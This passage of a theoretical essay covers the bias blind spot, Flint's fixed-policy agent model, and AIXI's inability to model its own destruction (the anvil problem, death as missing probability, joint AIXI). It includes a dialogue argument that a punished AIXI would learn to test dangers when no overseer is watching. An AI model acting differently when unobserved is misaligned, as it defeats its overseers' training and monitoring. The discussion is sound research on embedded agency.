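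### Looking inward for a bias

*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) traces the blind spot not only to the wish to look good but also to people's conviction that their perceptions directly reflect reality and to the weight they give to introspection. Suppose a manager wants to know whether a candidate's good looks swayed her. She searches her memory of the interview and finds no thought about his looks. To judge whether a candidate's looks swayed a colleague, she can only check whom the colleague hired. Her own judgment is transparent in Metzinger's sense, because she has access to her opinion but not to what shaped it.

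Her search is real evidence, but very weak. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the candidate's looks affected her opinion, and that introspection would reveal such an effect only 5% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance that she was biased is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3) ≈ 0.69.

She has learned almost nothing, but if she trusts introspection fully, she will put the chance at zero.

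In 2007 Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler asked people how they had reached their ratings. Those who judged themselves relied more on introspection, while those who judged others relied more on how people generally behave. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) repeated this with 404 people in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* and found only part of the pattern. Their participants relied more on general behaviour whether they judged themselves or others, though less strongly when they judged themselves. The difference in strategy explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

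This counts against introspection as the main reason some people have a larger blind spot than others. It is weaker evidence about why nearly everyone has one, because a cause that affects everyone equally would not produce differences between people. The measure of introspection also relied on participants' own reports, which themselves required introspection.

### How stable is it, and does it track ability?

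*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) measured the blind spot in individuals with a questionnaire covering 14 biases. Scores were fairly stable over eight days, correlating at 0.80 among 83 people who answered it twice. Among 661 others, 85% showed a blind spot, and only one person reliably showed the reverse.

Some of these people might be right to think they are less biased than others. If so, those with large blind spots should reason better than average, but Scopelliti and colleagues found only weak correlations with ability, some positive and some negative. People with larger blind spots did slightly worse on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and worse on a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers (a correlation of −0.23).

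In two experiments with 1,057 people in all, Mandel and colleagues found that participants with larger bias blind spots did better on a test of cognitive ability, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments. In the first experiment, abler people rated themselves as less biased, while in the second they rated others as more biased. The second experiment also measured how prone participants were to six biases, and the abler people's larger blind spots were not due to their being less biased. A person's confidence in her own objectivity is therefore very weak evidence of how objective she is.

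Mandel and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires produce much of the effect. Participants read that people show a certain bias, and then rate "the average respondent". They may be repeating what they have just read, whereas the description contains no information about them in particular. In line with this, 74% of participants in the first experiment gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, but only 50% did so for themselves. Ratings of others also varied less. In Pronin and colleagues' first survey, students rated a parent as less biased than the average American, and generally no less biased than themselves.

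The evidence for this explanation is not very strong. If people believe that others are more biased, more of their ratings of others will fall above the middle, whatever the reason for the belief. The explanation also fits the fake test poorly, because the students in that test judged a particular partner whose score and opinion they could see. But it is a good reason to distrust the size of the gap when people compare themselves with an "average" person.

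FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome of a replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) as "mixed". Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. But they also claimed fewer of the failings that people do notice, by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference Pronin and colleagues had not found in their much smaller samples. Some of the exemption is therefore probably ordinary self-flattery, which does not depend on failing to notice anything.

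### Flint's fixed policy

The participants in these studies thought that a test score could sway other people's opinions but not their own. *Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021) traces the exemption to a different origin, the usual model of an agent, in which the environment changes while the agent's policy stays the same. The policy can prescribe different actions at different times, but nothing that happens to the agent can alter the policy itself. This is the exemption assumption applied to an agent's reasoning, and Flint calls it the fixed policy assumption.

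Flint considers six cases, in which a person or a machine views itself, another person or another machine as an agent of this kind. People who view themselves this way may come to hate themselves. For example, someone who has done harm may conclude that an unchangeable part of her caused it, and spend her effort fighting that part when she could act differently. People may also put off a task, confident that they will be just as willing to do it later.

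If she views another person this way, she may see no point in negotiating, because he could not change even if he wanted to. Flint also includes a version of Newcomb's problem, in which experts have studied how someone decides and have set aside more money for her if they expect her to turn down a smaller sum. She tells herself that she is the sort of person who takes the smaller sum and that the experts know it, so she might as well take it.

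Engineers who view a machine this way may work hard on its decision algorithm and neglect the sensors and computing hardware that can fail. They may also believe they must solve every philosophical problem before switching the machine on, because they overlook designs that could change later.

Flint's other cases concern a machine whose program contains the agent model. If it looked for fixed values in people, it would misjudge a growing child. It might fight another machine when it could have bargained. If it applied the model to itself, it would not understand an engineer who was trying to modify it. Its actions would also sometimes differ from its predictions, because motors and chips are slow and make errors. The model allows for almost no faults in the machine itself, so the machine would look for the cause in its environment, much as Anna looked for the cause of the disagreement in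 Ben.

These are deductions about how such a machine would reason, and Flint does not test them on an actual machine. He also points out that engineers can use the agent model to design a machine without building that model into it. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can have a map of its own body without representing itself as an agent.

The fixed policy assumption can't explain the bias blind spot on its own. Someone who applied it to everyone would think the world can't affect other people's judgment any more than it can affect her own.

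### Does it explain procrastination?

Flint's account of procrastination can be checked with an example. A woman has a month to file her taxes. She would gain 5 by waiting until the last week, because the weather is good now, and lose 100 by missing the deadline. If her policy is fixed and includes filing in the last week, she gains 5 by waiting. But if there is a 10% chance that she will forget or stop caring, waiting carries an expected loss of 10, so on average she loses 5 overall. Waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is below 5%. Flint adds that people form habits, so each delay also makes the next one more likely.

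The account works here because there is a deadline. Suppose instead that she has been meaning to write to an old friend, and any week would do. If she puts it off because next week is just as good, the same policy will make her put it off next week and every week after that. If she believed her policy was fixed, she would have to predict that she would never write. When she says "I'll do it next week", she is counting on being different by then.

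People also seem to know well that they procrastinate. The students in Pronin and colleagues' second survey did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates. Pronin and colleagues also remark, citing their own experience, that people who recognise the planning fallacy afterwards still repeat it. A false belief in one's own constancy may encourage delay in some cases, but people without that belief still put things off.

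### A cat on the keyboard and a drink before the party

John Wentworth's *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (2019) considers the same problem from the standpoint of an AI trying to work out what people want. It argues that many of the difficulties arise because people are embedded agents.

In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI infers what its operator wants from what she types. Sometimes a cat walks across the keyboard, and the AI treats the resulting text as what she wants. A programmer adds a filter for cats, which also removes some confusing but important messages from the operator. Voice recognition would work better but would eventually have similar problems. Wentworth argues that no channel in the world carries all of a person's output and nothing else. If so, it doesn't help for the AI to be uncertain about which channel is the right one.

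Alcohol is another example. People often drink to lower their inhibitions, so a sober person may choose to spend an evening deciding differently. It seems sensible for the AI to ignore her drunken decisions, since people want different things when they are drunk, but doing so also overrides her sober choice. Wentworth leaves open how much weight each set of wishes should have.

A commenter objected that common sense already deals with most of these problems, and that AI systems will acquire it because it helps them predict things. Wentworth replied that an AI might understand that a cat was typing and still not care. If its objective refers to the keyboard, the cat's input counts as much as the operator's. This reply is sound, but the problem is now how to specify the objective, not how to understand people. The commenter had listed that as a separate problem and expected instructions in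 ordinary language to solve it.

People also don't exempt themselves from the effects of drinking. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party expects alcohol to impair her judgment about whether to drive. Drunkenness leaves plenty of evidence, including other people's stories the next day, whereas a halo effect leaves hardly any. This fits Pronin and colleagues' finding that people admit most readily to the failings they can notice.

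### When the simplification stops being one

In reply to a comment on his essay, Flint calls the agent model a lens that is useful to pick up and good to be able to put down. He thinks it is good enough for designing a robot vacuum cleaner, because computers correct their own errors and run the same program each time. Much of the theory also depends on the model. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers an agent's values from its behaviour. If those values could change arbitrarily at every step, almost any behaviour would fit almost any values.

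People need the simplification too. No one could agree to meet a friend on Friday if she first had to consider everything that might change her mind by then. The test for checking a channel also applies here, with *q* as the probability that something changes how she decides before she carries out her plan. She can treat her policy as fixed as long as the expected loss is smaller than the burden of a precaution. She can do so for a Friday lunch because *q* and the possible loss are both small. Neither is small for a drive home from a party, and handing over the keys is almost no burden, so that precaution is worthwhile.

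*q* is hard to estimate because introspection gives a figure near zero for exactly those influences that people can't notice, so the precaution never seems worth taking. The simplification then becomes a mistake, because she no longer knows she is making it. Most of the students who had rated themselves better than average declined to tick a different box that would have admitted a possible bias. Scopelliti and colleagues also found that people with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice and benefited less from training against a different bias, so they were less open to correction from outside.

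A record of past behaviour is a better guide than introspection. A writer whose last six "one-month" reports each took three months can plan on three for the next one, even if she feels certain that this time will be different.

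## AIXI and the falling anvil

A formal agent may be unable to represent the possibility of something going wrong with it, because its hypothesis class contains no world in which that happens. People are bad at noticing their own biases, but they can at least consider that they might have them.

### Alice and Everett

Bensinger (2014) illustrates this in *Bridge Collapse* with two machines called Alice and Everett. Alice is the agent, and Everett stands for everything else that affects whether she succeeds. Both are Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed list of rules and read and write digits on tapes. Each has one tape for input, one for output and one to work on. They take turns, and the only thing that passes between them is what each writes on its output tape, which appears on the other's input tape.

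Alice starts with four hypotheses about Everett and gives each a probability of 25%. She sends a 1 and gets a 1 back.

| Hypothesis about Everett | Reply to a 1 | Reply to a 0 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He always sends 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| He always sends 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| He copies her bit | 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| He reverses her bit | 0 | 1 | 25% | 0% |

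Alice prefers to receive 1s. If she sends another 1, both remaining hypotheses predict a 1 in return. If she sends a 0, only one of them does, so her chance of receiving a 1 is 50%. She therefore sends 1s forever. She never learns whether Everett copies her or always sends 1, because the two hypotheses differ only in what follows a 0, but she receives 1s either way.

Alice reasons perfectly about the bits. But suppose Everett copies her bits and, after her tenth 1, also changes the probabilities on her work tape. He might even rewrite her rules or stop her machine for good. Alice can't state any of these hypotheses, because each of hers is only a rule for which bit Everett sends next. That rule is the same whether Everett only copies her bits or also tampers with her work tape, so more hypotheses of this kind would not help her.

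A real machine can fall into a volcano, which would destroy it physically rather than harm it through the bits it receives as input. People can easily imagine something physically changing them, such as a pill that erases their memories, which is perhaps why the gap in Alice's hypotheses is easy to miss.

Bensinger contrasts Alice with TALE-SPIN, a 1976 story-writing program that treated gravity as a character that moved other characters around. In one story, gravity moved Henry Ant into a river and so ended up in the river too. Henry's friend Bill Bird rescued him, but gravity had no friends and could not swim, so it drowned. TALE-SPIN did not distinguish enough between kinds of things, while Alice distinguishes so sharply between her own thoughts and the world outside that she can't consider that both might be parts of one physical system.

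### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI is in the same position as Alice but has far more hypotheses, which include every environment a computer program can simulate. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines AIXI in three steps.

Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action and *e* the percept that follows. Each hypothesis ν (the Greek letter nu) gives a probability ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) for that percept. Before AIXI has seen anything, the hypothesis has the weight

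*w*(ν) = 2^(−*K*(ν)),

where *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Simple worlds therefore start with more weight, and a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with 1/1024 of its weight.

Bayes' rule then updates the weights to *w*(ν | *h*). AIXI's overall prediction, written ξ (xi), is the weighted average of what all the hypotheses predict:

ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) = Σ *w*(ν | *h*) × ν(*e* | *h*, *a*).

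Finally, AIXI compares policies. If the current step is *t*, a policy π has the value

*V*(π, *h*) = (1/Γ) × Σ γₖ × *r*ₖ × ξ(*e*ₜ…*e*ₖ | *h*, *a*ₜ…*a*ₖ).

The sum covers every step *k* from *t* onwards and every sequence of percepts that could arrive by then. The reward at step *k* is *r*ₖ, and the discount γₖ makes distant rewards count for less. Γ is the sum of the discounts from step *t* onwards, so *V* is an average reward per step. The policy π prescribes the actions *a*ₜ…*a*ₖ. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

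No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI isn't one of its own hypotheses, which are all computable. AIXItl, a version that a very large computer could run, considers only programs up to a length *l* that take at most a time *t* per step. It takes roughly *t* × 2^*l* per step itself, which is too long for it to be one of its own hypotheses. Later variants such as joint AIXI try to remove this limitation.

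Alice's limit comes from how the formula treats actions. Each ν takes actions as given and assigns probabilities only to percepts, while future actions always come from π applied to a complete and correct history. No hypothesis can represent something changing the history in AIXI's memory or making it follow a different policy, so the formula has no counterpart to the factor P(*a* | *s*) in Everitt and colleagues' physicalistic model. Oddly, if AIXI found an action in its records that it would never have chosen, this would not count for or against any hypothesis, because Bayes' rule scores hypotheses only on percepts.

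Better sensors don't remove the limit. Bensinger's dialogue about AIXI has two speakers. Rob gives Bensinger's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, and Xia is an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes a scanner that reports the state of each of AIXItl's transistors as a 0 or a 1. AIXItl could then learn how its hardware works and how its high-level computations correspond to that hardware. Rob replies that AIXItl would predict the scanner's output correctly but still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories.

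### The anvil

The anvil problem concerns a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and can drop an anvil on the box that holds its processor. The robot may predict the anvil's fall to the millimetre, but it also has to predict what it will see afterwards. If it has spent its life in a laboratory, Rob suggests, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view with the camera out of the way. It won't expect its observations to stop.

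A small calculation shows how the robot could come to drop the anvil. Suppose it earns 0.5 at every step if it leaves the anvil alone. It thinks that after the anvil lands, life will probably go on as before, but it gives a 1% chance to a world in which it will earn 1 at every step from then on. Dropping the anvil is then worth

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505,

so it drops the anvil. If it gave even a 1% chance to being destroyed and earning nothing more, this value would fall to 0.99 × 0.505, or just under 0.5, and it would leave the anvil alone.

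People learn that they can die by watching others die and reasoning that they are like them. AIXI has trouble making this inference. If it watches an anvil smash an identical machine, it receives one more percept, and its percepts keep arriving afterward. Its hypothesis class also does not contain AIXI, so it can't fully model the other machine as the same kind of thing as itself.

A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue suggested a case in which AIXI might do better. A single AIXI runs on machines in several cities, which share their data. Each time it loses a machine, it can no longer observe or act in that city. It survives each loss and can learn from it, so it has good reason to predict that losing the last machine would leave it unable to observe or act at all. Another commenter asked why it would care. It would care if it earned less reward in the cities where it had lost its machines,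 so this seems a good answer for an agent spread over many machines, though it doesn't help an agent that has only one.

AIXI could make the Cartesian mistake without expecting to live forever. Bensinger treats the two errors as logically distinct, since an agent might separate its thoughts from the physical world and still believe that those thoughts will end one day. He adds that an agent that avoided the Cartesian mistake would be much less likely to expect to live forever.

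### Teaching AIXI to keep away

The obvious remedy is to train AIXI. Xia proposes that a person lower its rewards whenever it starts to lift the anvil or wanders towards a volcano. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after training on eight dangers it should recognise a ninth and be able to avoid death without understanding it.

Rob answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers think is dangerous. If it met a threat they would probably not notice, it would expect no punishment and take no precautions. A mild punishment might not outweigh the hope of a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and a punishment big enough to outweigh that hope might dominate everything else AIXI does. AIXI would also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. It would then have reason to try the cliff edge when nobody was there, and it would find that nothing bad happened until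 it fell.

These replies are strong objections to training as a complete solution but weaker objections to training as a precaution, because parents also keep small children away from cliffs by methods that depend on someone watching. But children later come to understand why they were kept away, and whether AIXI could come to understand the danger depends on its hypotheses.

Xia therefore proposes changing the hypotheses. Besides 0 and 1, AIXI's environments could output a third symbol, "DEATH", after which they would output only "DEATH", or they could halt. Rob objects that this makes death possible but not likely. AIXI favours short programs, and he argues that for every program that reproduces the past and then outputs "DEATH" for ever, at least one shorter program reproduces the past and continues the earlier pattern.

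Xia offers as a counterexample the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, after which a good predictor should expect 2, then 0, and perhaps zeros forever. Rob grants this but replies that AIXI's experience before it reaches the cliff will rise and fall irregularly, and every run of zeros so far will have ended. He compares AIXI to someone who has burned and cut herself in strange ways while making toast one morning. She might reasonably expect another burn, but she wouldn't conclude that one more try will end the universe.

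Hutter seems less worried. According to a commenter's summary of a discussion with him, he thinks the problem won't matter in practice, because an agent can watch itself act through its own camera, as people see their own hand when they write. It would then form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. That exception is a problem for this view, because that part is inside the box the anvil would crush.

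### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypothesis class has always included histories in which experience ends. Another commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that some programs run forever without producing any more output. The dialogue is therefore wrong to treat the end of experience as something that AIXI's designers would have to add.

Such programs are in the class because no algorithm can sort them out. A computer can list all programs, but no general method can tell which of them will one day fall silent. AIXI's hypotheses are therefore semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may sum to less than one. Suppose a hypothesis gives a probability of 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to another, and allows no others. The remaining 0.1 is missing. In general, the missing probability, or loss, is

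*L*(*h*, *a*) = 1 − Σ ν(*e* | *h*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts.

Martin and colleagues propose interpreting this loss as the probability that the agent dies. AIXI can't choose its next action without a percept, so if none arrives, it stops acting. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. This zero follows from the value formula, in which a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the sum, so designers don't have to specify it.

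A reward of 0 may be better or worse than staying alive. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that everything ends before the reward arrives. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

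1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1,

while one that always takes action 2 gets

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent does better by choosing the safe action. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent does better by taking action 2, which may kill it. Subtracting the same amount from both rewards changes the best policy here because the reward for death stays at 0. In an ordinary model, where the probabilities sum to one, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change which policy is best.

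Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards can't be negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available. Death is the worst outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, as they usually do, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

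They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, instead of going on to improve itself. They admit that an agent looking for ways to die would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard.

### What survival teaches

Unlike the agent in these proofs, AIXI has to learn what its environment is like. It can never observe its own death, so all its evidence about risk comes from surviving. Suppose it considers two worlds equally likely, and they are identical except that one gives it a 10% chance of dying at every step and the other is safe. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9. The probability of that world falls from 50% to about 26% after 10 steps, and to about 1% after 44.

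Martin and colleagues prove that, whatever the true risk, AIXI's estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it approaches zero as it goes on living. They call the result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since the agent sees only the histories in which it is still alive.

The inference is sound. If many agents were split equally between these two worlds, about 99% of those still running after 44 steps would be in the safe one. The few survivors in the risky world have the same evidence, so they draw the same conclusion, and they could not survive to observe anything that would correct it.

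A cautious AIXI, on the other hand, can keep believing that an action it never tries would kill it. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI becomes sure that it will survive the safe action. But if it never jumps, its experience fits a world in which the jump is deadly just as well as one in which it is harmless, so it has no reason to change its mind about the cliff.

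The outcome then depends on whether AIXI treats the anvil as dangerous from the start. One of its hypotheses is a program that simulates the physical world, reads AIXI's percepts off the robot's hardware and stops producing output when the anvil crushes it. So it is too strong to say that AIXI can't conceive of its own death. But this program competes with others that match the past just as well and continue after the anvil lands. Bensinger thinks at least one of those will always be shorter. Neither he nor Martin and colleagues calculate the programs' weights, so the question remains open. Experience won't settle it either, because the program that ends can't gain weight relative to its rivals while AIXI is still running.

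### Death or ignorance?

Hutter and his co-authors proposed that the missing probability stands for death. Nine years later, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that they knew of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program may stop producing output for reasons unrelated to damage to the agent. On another reading, the missing probability is a defect in the prediction and means only that the hypothesis does not predict what comes next.

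One way to handle such a gap is to spread the missing probability over the other percepts in proportion to their existing probabilities. This makes AIXI certain that another percept will always arrive. In the perilous environment, always taking action 2 would then seem to be worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2. AIXI would choose it over the safe action and probably die within a few steps.

The other way is to treat the gap as total ignorance. The agent considers the set of all distributions that fill in the missing 0.1 somehow, called a credal set, and doesn't judge any of them more likely than another. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains the usual rule for choosing with a credal set. The agent finds each option's lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, then takes the option whose lowest value is highest, as if an adversary picked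 the distribution.

The earlier example shows how this differs from death. Suppose the percept with probability 0.6 brings a reward of 1, the one with probability 0.3 brings 0.5, and only the next step matters. If the missing 0.1 is death, the expected reward is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75.

If it is ignorance, the worst case is that the 0.1 belongs to the poorer percept, and the expected reward is

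0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

If the designers subtract 2 from both rewards, the value under ignorance also falls by 2, to −1.2. The value under death falls only to −1.05, because the reward for death stays at 0. An agent that treats the gap as ignorance therefore doesn't begin to seek death when its designers shift the rewards. But if the lowest reward any percept can bring is 0, the worst case is as bad as death, and the two readings give the same value. Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's standard value formula as a special case of the ignorance reading, which they find can be somewhat easier to compute.

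Designers can also replace AIXI's sum of rewards with another utility function. If a history that stops early is read as the agent's death, the designer then has to choose a value for death instead of getting 0 by default.

Both readings concern only whether more percepts will arrive, but someone who has eaten Arbital's mushroom keeps receiving them. Even if AIXI estimated its chance of dying perfectly, it would have no hypothesis in which an accident left it running with half its memories or a different goal.

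### Cai and the bridge

Bensinger instead proposes changing what a hypothesis is about. He explains this with another agent, Cai, which lives in a grid of coloured tiles that change according to simple rules. Cai sees cyan, magenta and yellow, and wants as many tiles as possible to be grey.

If Cai were a Cartesian agent, its hypotheses would describe how the tiles around it change and which colours it will see as a result, much as Alice's hypotheses describe Everett and his bits. The colours would seem to belong to a separate world, and Cai might expect to keep seeing them even if every tile in its brain changed state.

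A naturalized Cai knows that it is made of tiles. In Bensinger's picture, it occupies the middle nine squares of a grid of 81, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. Besides its hypotheses about how tiles behave, it has bridge hypotheses about which tiles correspond to its percepts, decisions and goals. For example, it might suppose that it sees cyan when its sensor tile is in a certain state. It can also suppose that it sees nothing when its body is in certain states, such as crushed by an anvil.

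From here Cai can work out that it should look after its body. If its sensor fails, its beliefs will no longer match the tiles around it, and it will turn fewer tiles grey, which it doesn't want. The same reasoning applies to the part of its brain that holds its goals. If a pill would change that part, a future Cai would stop making grey tiles, so Cai avoids the pill. Its programmers don't have to list the dangers in advance or give it a special fear of death.

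Alice and AIXI have a bridge too, but it is fixed. The bit that Everett writes simply is the bit that Alice sees, and no evidence can change this. Cai can test its bridges. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that its percepts depend on the sensor tile, and 0.7 to the hypothesis that it sees the neighbouring tiles whatever state the sensor is in. Then something damages the sensor slightly and its view goes dim. If the first hypothesis gave this a probability of 0.9 and the second only 0.1, the first rises to

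(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

Cai has learned from minor damage what major damage would do.

Naturalized induction is the general project of building reasoners like this. Whereas AIXI looks for the simplest program that would send it its percepts, a naturalized reasoner looks for the simplest lawful world in which something like itself would come to have them. It therefore has to weigh the simplicity of the world and the bridge together.

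One commenter on the dialogue about AIXI doubted that bridges add anything. If AIXI holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera and everything in view turns upside down, it will soon work out that the glass flips the image and that the world hasn't changed. The commenter asked why this isn't already a bridge, since AIXI has learned how something between itself and the world affects what it sees. Part of the answer is that the glass and the camera are both objects in AIXI's hypothesised world, whereas a bridge hypothesis covers the last step, from the machine's state to the percept, and allows for there being no percept. But the commenter also asked what in such a hypothesis identifies one end of the bridge as the agent itself, in a way that would change how the agent acts. The story of Cai describes the right behaviour but doesn't give a rule that would produce it.

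Xia makes the same point, complaining that a call to be more naturalistic is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm". She says nobody has shown that combining simple worlds with simple bridges would improve predictions. Bensinger has Rob accept this as a completely reasonable worry. In 2014, Bensinger considered even a formal account of how bridge hypotheses should work to be an open problem.

### Could AIXI grow out of it?

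A commenter, V_V, questioned whether the distinction between Cartesian and naturalistic agents is fundamental. V_V argued that an intelligent agent learns whatever model best explains its observations, so if the best model includes the agent itself, a sufficiently intelligent agent will learn that, provided it doesn't kill itself first. V_V gave people as an example. They start out as intuitive dualists, who think of the mind as separate from the body, but they revise this view as they learn more. Even those who say they believe in souls know that drugs and head injuries affect how a person thinks.

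It isn't certain that people begin as dualists. *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism* (Chudek, McNamara and colleagues, 2013) contrasts that view with the possibility that people learn dualism gradually by growing up in cultures with a Cartesian intellectual tradition. V_V's argument requires only that many people are dualists at some point and later revise that belief.

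Bensinger agreed with V_V that an agent like Alice can consider an accident that permanently reduces the reward it can get. He also granted that if some crude fix made AIXI's errors harmless, there would be no need to give up its method of induction. But he thought an agent has to know much more about its physical workings than just when it will die.

A parent commented on the later dialogue that children would often maim or kill themselves if nobody watched them. Bensinger replied that his criticism would fail if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one, but he expected that it never would. Human dualists may believe that the mind survives the body, but they can also understand the claim that it doesn't, so evidence can change their view.

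V_V is probably right about much of what AIXI could learn to predict. After enough small accidents, AIXI could learn that its actions no longer have their usual effects after certain blows to its processor. It would treat a change in itself as a fault in its motors, but that would often be enough to make it careful.

The substitute works much less well for improvements. More memory would improve AIXItl's future decisions, but AIXItl can't count this as a benefit because it plans as though those decisions will be the best ones anyway. Learning would change the weights of its hypotheses but not the formula that uses them. By contrast, a person who finds out that sleep improves her judgement can put off a decision until the morning.

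Another commenter on *Bridge Collapse* hoped that this blind spot might make AI safer, because a Cartesian AI that grabbed nearby computing power might overwrite its own hardware, like a fuse blowing. Bensinger replied that a Cartesian AI would be so bad at changing itself that it would probably never become generally intelligent. He was more worried that work on Cartesian AI would occupy the researchers who care most about clean, understandable designs while someone else built a dangerous system by trial and error.

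Yudkowsky partly defended the work on AIXI. He thought AIXI was much closer to a description of a naturalistic AI with unlimited computing power than Eurisko, an earlier self-modifying program by Douglas Lenat, was to AIXI. But he held that AIXI's method of induction can't serve as a foundation, because a system needs a model of how it works to modify itself stably.

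## Attempts to put AIXI inside its own world

Bensinger wanted to replace AIXI's hypotheses with a new kind. Other researchers have kept most of AIXI and tried to make its hypotheses cover the agent's own actions. The most direct way is to have AIXI predict its actions by the same rules as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, but in a LessWrong post with the same title, Wyeth (2025) wrote that he had found no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent.

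### Actions as evidence

Each of AIXI's hypotheses takes the agent's actions as given and predicts only the percepts. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis ν is a rule that generates the whole history, so it also gives a probability ν(*a* | *h*) that the agent will take action *a* after history *h*. When the agent acts, Bayes' rule changes the weight of each hypothesis to

*w*(ν | *h*, *a*) = *w*(ν | *h*) × ν(*a* | *h*) / ξ(*a* | *h*),

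where ξ(*a* | *h*) is the weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses gave to that action. AIXI's weights, by contrast, stay the same until the next percept arrives.

Suppose a machine can press a left or a right button and considers two worlds equally likely. In one world its processor is overheating, which makes it press left with probability 0.9, and the next percept brings a reward with probability 0.2. In the other world the processor is cool, the machine presses left with probability 0.3, and the reward comes with probability 0.8. The buttons don't affect the reward in either world.

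AIXI would expect a reward with probability 0.5 whichever button it pressed. Joint AIXI treats a press as a symptom. If it presses left, the probability of overheating rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the probability of a reward falls to

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

If Joint AIXI presses right, the probability of overheating falls to 0.125 and the probability of the reward is 0.725. It therefore presses right, although doing so does not cool the processor.

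Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. Unlike AIXI, it can represent the effect of its hardware's state on what it does, which is the factor P(*a* | *s*) in Everitt and colleagues' formula. The drawback is that it treats a button that changes nothing as worth choosing.

Joint AIXI also keeps the exemption assumption when it plans. Like AIXI, it picks the best action at every future step and assumes it will carry out the plan. For example, the machine might first decide whether to drop an anvil on its processor, and then write a 0 or a 1. If it leaves the anvil alone, writing 1 gives a reward of 0.8. If it drops the anvil, there is a 90% chance that the processor breaks and the machine can write only 0, which gives no reward. Otherwise the processor survives and writing 1 gives a reward of 1.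 The machine can't tell from what it observes between the two steps whether the processor broke.

Joint AIXI evaluates the plan "drop the anvil, then write 1" by assuming that it carries out both steps. This excludes the worlds where the processor breaks, because the machine never writes 1 in them. In the remaining world, the processor stays intact and the plan earns a reward of 1. Joint AIXI therefore drops the anvil, even though the average reward for doing so is at most 0.1. It has a hypothesis about the damage but discards it when evaluating plans in which it acts normally afterwards. A hypothesis that the anvil ruins the rewards whatever the machine writes would still deter it, but ordinary AIXI can have that hypothesis too.

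### An environment that only copies

An agent that predicts its own actions might also be worse at learning about the world. To investigate this, Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns each of the agent's actions, 0 or 1, as both its percept and its reward.

AIXI's model learns this environment whatever the agent does. Suppose the copying hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1000. It predicts every percept with certainty, so the probability AIXI's model gives to all the percepts so far can never fall below 1/1000. Each time the model gives the right percept a probability of 1/2 or less, this overall probability falls by at least half, which can happen at most nine times. The same reasoning works for any threshold below 1, so the model's predictions approach certainty.

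This guarantee fails for joint AIXI. Let ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) be the probability of the percepts on the left when the agent takes the actions on the right, found by multiplying the model's predictions at each step. In the copying environment, the percepts equal the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions,

ξ(*a*₁…*a*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

However many steps of copying the model has observed, this sequence always has later steps at which the model assigns the correct percept a probability clearly below 1.

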